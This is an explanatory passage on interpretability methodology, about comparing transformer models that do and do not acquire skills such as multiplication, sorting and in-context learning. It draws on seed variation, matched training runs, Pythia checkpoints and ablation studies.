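The added loss is enough to make a model multiply, but it is not the only way. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit problems with no written steps and no added loss. Accuracy was 89% with a space between digits and 1% without spaces, even though the run without spaces lasted twice as long. The models trained with spaces learned the middle digits last, and the model trained without spaces never learned them. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the usual training method, gradient descent on a next-token loss, but here the same method worked once the format changed.

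Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because a transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces, the position that holds one digit must also compute the next. They found that activations at the space before a digit form a ring, with the angle corresponding to the incoming carry. They tested this with activation patching on pairs of problems with the same or nearly the same sum of products in a column but different carries. In 84% of cases for column 3, copying the activation at the space from one problem to the other after the fifth of the six layers changed the digit to the one implied by the new carry.

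Each pair was matched on the column's products, so this test cannot distinguish a stored carry from a stored running sum, which is the carry plus those products. It does show that a successful model uses at least one of these quantities, which Bai and colleagues did not establish for theirs.

This comparison has weaknesses too. The 89% is the best of three seeds (the others reached 80% and 78%), while there was only one run without spaces. Adding a space frees a position for predicting the next digit, but it also lengthens the sequence and gives the model more positions in which to compute. Satariyan and colleagues propose separating these effects by, for example, putting spaces only in the answer.

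Another group succeeded by changing the data. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers from random weights to multiply numbers of one to five digits. Accuracy on four-digit problems was 8% with numbers in their usual form, 28% with the answer's digits reversed, 73% with shorter numbers padded with zeros, and 100% with both changes.

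Sometimes no single change is enough. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) started from a one-layer model that could not do five-digit multiplication at all and tried three changes in various combinations (*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*).

| More layers | Answer reversed | More easy problems | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.0 |
| no | yes | no | 0.0 |
| no | no | yes | 0.0 |
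| yes | no | no | 1.6 |
| yes | yes | no | 8.7 |
| yes | no | yes | 64.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 99.9 |

A researcher who changed only one thing about the original model at a time would have seen almost no improvement, and might have dismissed all three changes. But in a model that already had more layers and more easy problems, reversing the answer raised accuracy from 64.9% to 99.9%. A matched pair measures the effect of one factor at particular values of the others, and the effect can be very different at other values.

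All of these models are transformers that read digits in a row. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the need for distant inputs comes from laying the digits out in a row, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the products of the digits of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell repeatedly from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

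Wei's network had a much easier task because the grid contains every partial product from the start and training supplied the correct result of each step. The experiment covers only binary numbers, and small transformers given the same grid failed on longer numbers. But the experiment does show that the dependence on distant inputs is not inherent in multiplication. Bai and colleagues' diagnosis can still be right for a transformer that receives the digits in a row and must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

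### What makes a good pair

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, strictly defines two models as matched if their code, data, initial weights, number of training updates and tests are identical and only the stated factor differs. Models from different families, such as Qwen and Llama, are usually far from meeting this definition. The standard model and the one with the added loss come much closer to meeting it than the standard and step-trained models do.

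Some factors make an exact match impossible. A model trained on written steps, for example, cannot have the same training data as one trained without them. The researcher also has to decide what counts as an equal training budget. If both models train on each problem equally often, the one with written steps trains on more tokens, but if both train on the same number of tokens, it trains on fewer problems. A practical way to rule out a shortage of training is to train the weaker model for much longer than the stronger one, as Bai and colleagues did.

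Tsiokos' experiments include both a poor comparison and a better one. He trained small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, on a game in which predicting the next board requires adding up numbers on the current one. Networks that received the exact sums misread at most one of 24,435 boards, while those he trained to output the sums misread between 473 and 815. This comparison is poor because the two groups differed in three ways: whether they received the sums, how accurate the sums were, and whether he had trained them to output sums.

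In a follow-up, he changed only whether a network's own sums fed into its prediction. Connecting them reduced misread boards from 331 to 259 with one seed, from 725 to 69 with another and from 637 to 58 with a third. The connection helped every time, but comparing networks from only one seed could have made its effect look either modest or very large.

In another matched comparison, even the direction of the effect depended on the seed. Training on exact probabilities instead of randomly sampled outcomes reduced the number of misread boards with two seeds, from 58 to 2 and from 328 to 1, but increased it with the third, from 87 to 149.

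## Can one training recipe yield both successes and failures?

Tsiokos found that the seed could change the size of an effect and even reverse it. This variation is useful to researchers who need both positive and negative models, because some training recipes produce both if repeated with enough seeds.

Runs that differ only in their seed share an architecture, training data and a training budget, so none of these can explain why one run learns to multiply and another does not. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one between the step-trained and standard models, whose training differed in several ways. It also resembles a randomised trial, because the researcher picks the seeds arbitrarily. Every model is the same size, so size cannot explain why some runs have both a certain attention head and the ability to multiply.

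Attributing a difference in behaviour to the seed explains little, because two runs with different seeds end up differing in almost all of their weights. The researcher still has to find out which internal difference matters. Confounders can also arise during training. For example, a run that goes badly wrong may lack both the head and the skill, even though the missing head didn't cause the missing skill.

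### Adding numbers longer than those in training

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, a revision of a 2025 paper), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers of many sizes to add, using 200 random seeds for each size. The training problems had up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40. To help the models handle longer numbers, the researchers had them write the answer backwards and added "index hints", labels that show which digits line up.

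At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. This matters for the debate about emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as models grow. Researchers usually train one model at each size and plot its score. If one model lands in the low cluster and the next larger one lands in the high cluster, the plot shows a sudden leap. With other seeds, the models stay in one cluster and the plot rises steadily. Using the same seed number at every size does not help, because the starting weights it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another.

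Suppose that 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% of runs succeed at four successive model sizes. The most common score jumps from low to high between the second and third sizes, although the share of successful runs rises by 15 points at every step. Zhao and colleagues saw much the same pattern in models trained on addition. The most common score jumped at a particular size, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. When the researchers varied the number of attention heads instead, such runs appeared at two heads per layer. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task, well below the size at which most runs succeed.

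Failures below and above the minimum need different explanations. In a second task, counting from one number up to another, every one-layer model, however wide, was nearly perfect at the trained lengths but failed at longer ones. These failures reflect the model's design. When a larger model fails although others of exactly the same design succeed, the design cannot be the whole reason. The larger model that fails is usually the better negative model for the difference question.

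The counting task also shows how an average over seeds can mislead. As Zhao and colleagues widened the four-layer models, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The successful runs kept getting better with width, but runs were less likely to succeed at moderate widths. The average alone could therefore lead a reader to conclude wrongly that moderately wide models are worse at counting.

### Do the clusters depend on the scoring?

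All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate differences between models. A model that has a 99% chance of getting each of 40 digits right, independently, gets about 67% of the sums right. At 90% per digit, it gets about 1.5%. A sceptic could therefore suspect that the two clusters come from the scoring rule.

Zhao and colleagues checked this with a continuous measure of error:

$$\text{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_{i} L_i(x)$$

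Here $X$ is the set of test problems and $L_i(x)$ is the loss of model $f$ on token $i$ of problem $x$. The measure uses the highest token loss in each problem because errors are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them. It has no pass/fail threshold, so a small change in a model's probabilities produces only a small change in the score. The addition runs still formed clusters. The failing counting runs were more spread out, so the division was less sharp.

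### Restarting part of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times costs far too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with about half a billion weights, and randomised its final attention layer and its output layer. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

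| Share of exam questions in the training data | Accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, but the models near 0% scored lower because they did not answer in the required format. The two clusters therefore differ mainly in whether a model has learned to answer multiple-choice questions. A researcher who labelled the clusters "knowledgeable" and "ignorant" would look for the wrong mechanism.

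Here too, the clusters persisted under a continuous loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster for the 10% mixture (p < 0.001). The distribution of the same models' loss on their training data had one smooth peak. A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, consistently scored around 25% or above with the 10% mixture, so the mixture produced no clear failures at that size.

This experiment only imitates independent pretraining runs. All 80 models inherited most of their weights from the same original run and were relearning a skill that the original model already had. The results show how often a partly erased model recovers the skill, which may differ from how often a new model would acquire it. But the shared weights probably make the models easier to compare internally, since corresponding heads in the lower layers start out identical.

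Zhao and colleagues also trained models from random weights to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should move the main verb's auxiliary to produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data could favour one or the other. With a mixture that mostly favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, and some scored 0%. The three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%.

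A model that scores 0% here has learned the cruder rule and applies it consistently. An explanation of its failure therefore has to include both what the model lacks and what it does instead.

### Choosing a recipe with both outcomes

The best model sizes for studying successes and failures are those at which both occur reasonably often. Adjusting the amount of relevant training data can also achieve this balance, as the exam experiment shows. The table gives the average number of runs needed to collect ten of the rarer outcome, and the chance that all five runs of a pilot study would have the same outcome.

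| Share of runs that succeed | Runs needed for ten failures | Chance that five runs all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 6% |
| 80% | 50 | 33% |
| 95% | 200 | 77% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 95% |

If a handful of runs all succeed, making the model slightly smaller or removing some of the relevant data may take less compute than training hundreds more runs to find a failure. However, a model barely large enough to learn a skill may use a different mechanism from a much larger model, so the findings may not carry over.

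### When seeds make little difference

Full pretraining runs can be much more consistent. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia suite, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Trott used these runs to compare seeds and sizes. Each run lasted 143,000 updates on the same collection of English documents. The new seeds changed the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences, so both the sequences and their order differed between seeds.

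Accuracy was generally similar across seeds at each model size. On the four benchmarks where every model beat chance, van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. Both had loss spikes (sudden rises in training loss). On the hardest benchmarks, every model scored at about chance, so there were no positive models to study.

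Similar averages concealed considerable disagreement on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 for most of training. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be with four equally popular options, then two models gave the same answer to about 62% of questions. Much of this disagreement may be guesswork by small models, so one question that model A gets right and model B gets wrong is poor evidence of a difference in skill.

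These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues. Seeds seem to matter most when a model has barely enough capacity or relevant data to learn a skill, or when the training data fits more than one rule. They matter less for overall loss and for broad benchmarks, which average over many abilities. Ten runs per size are also too few to find uncommon failures. If all ten runs show a behaviour, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

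Nobody has tested this at the scale of current commercial models, at least not with public weights. According to Van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ten times, but those checkpoints are not public.

### Failures that are simply broken

A failed run may have much more wrong with it than one missing skill. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with the GPT-2 Small architecture, changing only the seed. Five converged and three did not. He measured their quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and by accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. He also scored how well a neuron's weights reveal which inputs activate it, one measure of how easy a model is to interpret.

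| | Five converged models | Three failed models |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.0 to 19.7 | 21.6 to 39.5 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 25% to 27% | 15% to 21% |
| Readability score | 33.6 to 38.4 | 40.7 to 49.2 |
| Variety of internal signals in early layers | 98 to 107 | 30 to 46 |

All three failed models scored as more readable than any converged model. Their internal signals had lost much of their variety, and a model that represents fewer distinctions may well be easier to describe. A researcher who treated readability as a sign of a good mechanism would therefore rank the failed models best. Oskin avoids this by excluding runs based on quality alone, before he computes any readability score, and by reporting the excluded runs.

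The same precaution helps with the difference question. Oskin's failed models are a poor contrast for studying a specific skill such as multiplication because they are worse at language in general, much like the model that outputs gibberish instead of refusing. Better negative models would have about the same perplexity as the positive ones and lack only the skill in question. The two outlying Pythia runs are also poor choices for studying a specific ability, but they are good choices for studying unstable training.

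### Runs with the wrong label

A model near the pass mark may pass or fail by chance. Suppose a model must solve at least 90% of multiplication problems to count as positive, and its true accuracy is 88%. It will pass a test of 100 problems about a third of the time, but a test of 1,000 problems only about 3% of the time.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured this kind of error in small reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. The agents had to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world. A run counted as having acquired the task if it succeeded on at least 75% of 32 maps at two consecutive checks. Of 30 runs of a network with memory, 26 passed. He then replayed the saved checkpoints three more times, changing only the random choices the agents made as they acted, and the verdict changed for eight of the 30 runs. He estimates that 76% of the variation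 in the verdict was evaluation noise, although this estimate is quite uncertain with only 30 runs.

The final success rate was much more reliable, with noise accounting for 16% of the variation between seeds. To see why this affects the design of a study, let $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ be the real variance between runs and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ the variance from evaluation. The average verdict over $n_s$ seeds, each evaluated $n_r$ times, has variance

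$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_r}$$

Repeating the evaluation reduces only the evaluation noise, not the real variation between seeds. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in how often two kinds of agent acquire the task requires 93 seeds with one evaluation each, but 46 with three. For final success, where most of the variation is between seeds, repeating the evaluation reduces the number of seeds only from 11 to nine.

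The exact figures apply only to one simple game, but the same problem arises whenever a language model samples its answers at random. It largely disappears when the runs' scores form well-separated clusters. If every run scores either below 10% or above 90%, a pass mark of 50% will rarely mislabel one. Runs that score between the clusters need more testing, or the researcher can leave them out of the main comparison.

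### Successes that generalise differently

Even correctly labelled positive models may not form a single group. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration, using copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the data order and the starting weights of a small added output layer. They performed similarly on ordinary test data, but differently on pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks whether the sentences share their words will wrongly classify the first as implying the second.

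Juneja and colleagues sorted the models by blending their weights. For models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they computed

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$$

for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measured the loss of each blend. Between some pairs the loss stayed low all the way, and between others it rose in the middle. Grouping the models by the height of this barrier gave two clusters. Models in the smaller one tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one were sensitive to grammatical structure. The barrier used only ordinary test data, yet it predicted how a model would do on the specially designed pairs.

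The runs in one cluster might just have been slower and would later have joined the other. Naomi Saphra, a team member, describes this worry in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). To check, the researchers examined several checkpoints from each run on a related task, recognising duplicate questions. Some models near the boundary moved to the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it. The same check is needed before calling any run a failure.

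*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) connected such a split to the models' mechanisms. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, typically of 16 numbers, keeping the order of the data fixed and varying only the starting weights. All the models they compared sorted lists of the trained length perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, accuracy stayed at 100% in some models and fell to about zero in others, so an average would describe none of them.

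The models that needed both attention layers also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while those that needed only one did not. Longer lists drawn from the same range contain more numbers that are close together. The models that needed only one layer had trouble with these and failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers. Random tests rarely included such lists, so these models had appeared perfect. A more varied test would have separated the two groups without any need to examine their internals.

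Gatmiry and colleagues could steer a model towards either mechanism by changing the scale of the starting weights in different layers. This is better evidence about the cause of the split than a comparison of seeds that happened to succeed or fail, because they controlled the relevant feature of the starting weights. Using both layers is not always better, though. When they trained models to find the smallest number in a list, those that used one attention layer did better on longer lists.

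### The same mechanism in a different place

Sometimes the difference between successful runs is much smaller. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main 14-million-weight model, certain heads in layer 3 attend from "lamb" to the word before it, and ablating them makes the model worse at separating the two meanings. Across nine other seeds of the same model, performance improved at similar points in training, and the largest changes in attention always came between updates 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most strongly to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

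Counting the positive models that have such a head "in layer 3" would miss about half of them and make the head look far less important than it may be. Defining the head by what it attends to avoids this. However, Rivière and Trott did not ablate the heads in the other nine seeds, so it is likely but not certain that they do the same job. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar exception in models that match opening and closing brackets. One extra seed reached comparable accuracy with specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second.

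When models are small enough, researchers can label every training run by its mechanism. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does this for three-layer transformers in which three possible induction circuits compete. Because the researchers already knew the three candidates, they could keep one circuit at a time in each trained model, remove the other two, and record which circuit alone gave the lowest loss. They tested several thousand seeds this way in a few hours on eight GPUs.

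### Do networks that add on a clock share an algorithm?

The number of mechanisms in a set of models can depend on how abstractly one describes them. The best-known dispute concerns modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 5 + 9 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Small networks learn to place each number on a circle, with 5 at 150° and 9 at 270°.

One proposed mechanism, called the "clock", adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Another, called the "pizza", averages the two points instead. For numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle of $n$ positions, the average is

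$$\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{n}\left(\cos\frac{\pi(a+b)}{n},\ \sin\frac{\pi(a+b)}{n}\right)$$

In the example this point lies at 210°, and doubling that angle again gives 420°. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their average falls at the centre and loses information. Networks can compensate by using several circles, with the numbers going round each one at a different rate, or frequency.

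Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that changing the training settings could change which mechanism a network learned, and that one network could contain both. This seemed to refute the idea that networks trained on the same task converge on the same solution. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both mechanisms are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

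The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. According to McCracken and colleagues, neurons of one frequency respond to a set of candidate answers that includes the right one, and combining several frequencies singles it out. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of $n$, if each neuron's response follows a single-frequency wave. They found that neurons in networks with one to four layers largely fit this description, and that the number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted.

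Both sides can be right, since they describe the networks at different levels of detail. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. The common description helps explain what successful networks share, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of a particular ablation, which depends on the details.

Two networks that have mastered modular addition give the same answer to all $n^2$ possible problems, so their behaviour cannot show whether they use the same mechanism. In sorting, however, two mechanisms that agree on lists of 16 numbers can disagree on lists of 100. A description broad enough to cover both mechanisms would leave out why one of them fails.

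## What can model sizes and training checkpoints isolate?

Many training recipes never produce both successes and failures, however many seeds a researcher tries. The researcher can instead compare a small model that fails with a large one that succeeds, or compare one model before and after it acquires the behaviour. Neither comparison requires training new models if a developer has already published suitable ones. The Pythia suite, for instance, includes models with up to 12 billion weights and 154 checkpoints of each.

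### What each comparison holds fixed

Most readers would complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Pythia model with 70 million weights did not learn the task, but the one with 160 million did. Both models trained on the same text for the same number of updates, so neither the data nor the length of training explains the difference.

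The difference in capacity might explain it, but that difference has several parts. The larger model has 12 layers instead of six, and 144 attention heads instead of 48. It also has a lower loss on text in general, so it does better at many other tasks and has learned many things unrelated to John and Mary. Any of these could show up as an internal difference between the two models.

Two checkpoints from one run share an architecture, a dataset and starting weights. They differ in the amount of training, and therefore in everything the model learned in between. Their internals are also easier to compare, because head 6 in layer 4, for example, is the same head at both checkpoints.

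A great deal can change between two checkpoints early in training. At about update 1,000, Pythia models begin to separate the two meanings of words like "lamb", and induction heads appear at about the same time. Trott's *How a model got its weights* also describes a study by Chang and colleagues of models with about 124 million weights. Around update 1,000, those models' predictions were closest to predictions based only on how often each token occurs. Later they were closest to predictions based on the previous token, then the previous two, three and four. A researcher who compares update 512 with update 2,000 to explain one new skill will therefore also find differences due to many others.

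### When heads start attending to the previous token

Trott measured the timing of one simple mechanism across both sizes and seeds. He looked for "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one immediately before it, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). For head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

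where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to token $i-1$ when processing token $i$. If a sentence has four tokens and these shares are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. Trott averaged the scores over sentences from ten English stories and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

In all four sizes, the highest score began to rise sharply at about 1,000 updates, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single smooth function of the number of updates accounted for 95% of the variation across all sizes and seeds. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The correlation between two models' curves averaged 0.99 when the models differed only in seed and 0.95 when they differed in size. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate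 strongly.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, Trott found only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

He did not ablate the heads, so the experiment shows when they begin to attend to the previous token, but not what the models use them for. Twelve of his 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 updates, and at most one falls between updates 1,000 and 50,000. These are enough to find when this attention begins, but not to track the heads afterwards.

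### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

The experiment illustrates a more general proposal. Trott lists five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond, and suggests induction heads as a good example because they seem to correspond in four of these ways.

| Correspondence | What the two mechanisms share | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Models of various sizes have heads that meet the definition |
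| Developmental | They form at similar points in training | They follow similar paths during training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | They tend to be at similar relative depths |
| Relational | They interact with other parts in the same way | They rely on a previous-token head |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region or form a similar shape in the space of weights or activations | Trott makes no claim |

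A researcher who counts how many positive and negative models have "the same" mechanism should first decide what makes two mechanisms the same. The 1-back heads would match across seeds if the criterion were timing, but often would not if it were the layer.

### Following circuits through training

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at checkpoints throughout each model's training on 300 billion tokens. They also measured the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion weights.

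Besides indirect object identification, they used three simple tasks. The model had to choose a pronoun to match a name, choose a verb to match its subject ("The keys on the cabinet are"), and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint, an automated search estimated how important each connection in the model was and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

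Apart from the smallest model, all sizes ended up about equally good at each task, and they generally learned it after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster, and on indirect object identification, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. The relevant heads appeared when performance improved or just before. For example, "name-mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

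The heads doing a given job sometimes changed later. In the model with 160 million weights, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Performance did not fall, because other heads took over. So an explanation that names a particular head may be correct for only some checkpoints, even within one training run.

The overall algorithm was more stable than the roles of individual heads. Tigges and colleagues divided the circuit for indirect object identification into three steps and used a form of activation patching to measure how much each step relied on the expected heads. The scores were generally above 50% and did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. They were also high in larger models, although the circuit in the 160-million-weight model lacked one type of head found in the others. Tigges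 and colleagues conclude that circuits in small, finished models can be informative about larger models and longer training.

Trott's results support the claim about timing and extend it from one run per size to nine. The claim about size looks less secure, because the heads that matter most for learning from examples in a prompt differ between small and large models. Tigges and colleagues themselves warned that harder tasks, which small models cannot do at all, may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Those are also the tasks on which researchers most need to compare a small model that fails with a large model that succeeds.

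### Why timing alone is weak evidence

Even if a mechanism and a behaviour appear together, the mechanism may not cause the behaviour. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) presented the best-known example of the two appearing together in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), and induction heads formed in the same window. The pattern held across models of many sizes, except those with one layer, which developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

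Olsson and colleagues listed several reasons for caution. The models might at this point learn a general ability to combine the work of different layers, which would be a confounder because it would make many other mechanisms possible along with induction heads. The large models had only 15 checkpoints, so changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous. Although the difference in loss stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, the mechanism behind it might have changed. The ablations that tie induction heads to in-context learning also covered only the smaller models.

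Later work on "function vector" heads, a rival mechanism to induction heads, shows how timing can mislead. A prompt might give ten countries with their capitals and then an eleventh country, leaving the model to infer the task. Function vector heads carry a signal that represents the task, and researchers can make the model perform it by inserting this signal into a prompt without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some of the heads with a large effect on such tasks did not behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

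*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In the finished models, ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy on in-context learning tasks much more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. Timing alone would have suggested that induction heads mattered more, because accuracy in the Pythia models began to rise at about update 1,000, along with induction heads, and function vector heads did not appear until about update 16,000.

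Ablating the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy, but some of these were also strong function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally.

The two groups measured different behaviours, so these results refute Olsson and colleagues less directly than they may seem to. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed with model size. Induction heads may also have caused the initial rise in accuracy on the example-based tasks, before function vector heads existed.

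Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads began as induction heads, and they suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, a head might implement both mechanisms, with its induction score falling as it does more than induction. They consider this less likely because ablating function vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance a lot. Biderman and colleagues give a different account, in which models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

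### Changing the training run

Olsson and colleagues did change training in one way. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier token. In the first layer, a key normally describes only its own token, whereas an induction head needs to know which token came before. That is why induction normally takes two layers. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key $k_j$ at position $j$ with the previous one:

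$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the original coincidence, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. However, blended keys could help any mechanism that uses the previous token, not just induction.

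Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened more directly. They trained BERT models, which predict hidden words from the words on both sides. During training, some heads suddenly begin to attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as from a noun to its adjective. Soon afterwards, the models improve at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To find out whether the attention pattern causes the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

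$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(a,b) \in G} w_{ab}$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, $G$ is the set of word pairs in which one word depends grammatically on the other, and $w_{ab}$ is the largest attention weight between words $a$ and $b$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the attention pattern, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 updates. Each question in the grammar test is a choice between two sentences, so guessing would score 50%.

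| Treatment of grammatical attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising the pattern throughout training reduced grammar accuracy by seven points. The penalised models were also worse at predicting words in general, but this is not enough to explain the result, because the models rewarded for the pattern had an even higher loss with no drop in grammar accuracy.

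Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. That is too strong if it means all grammatical ability, since 67% is well above chance, and they acknowledge that the models eventually find other ways to represent some grammar. The penalty also blocks a route by which information about neighbouring words reaches the prediction. Penalising attention to an equal number of unrelated words would help show whether the original penalty harms grammar specifically.

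Penalizing a mechanism during training lets the rest of the network adapt to its absence, while ablating it in a finished model does not. Chen and colleagues point out that an ablation can do damage even if the mechanism has become useless, like the human tailbone, because other parts of the network are entangled with it.

The effect also depends on when the intervention happens. The attention pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than usual after a brief penalty, but after a long one it never appeared suddenly as it usually does. Lifting the penalty at around 6,000 updates, while the network was learning an alternative strategy, produced the worst models.

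### Comparing models at equal loss

Researchers cannot always afford to retrain a model, but published checkpoints let them compare sizes better by matching models on loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model finishes training at a loss of 2.8 and cannot multiply, while a large one finishes at 2.3 and can. The researcher can then test multiplication at the checkpoint where the large model's loss was also 2.8.

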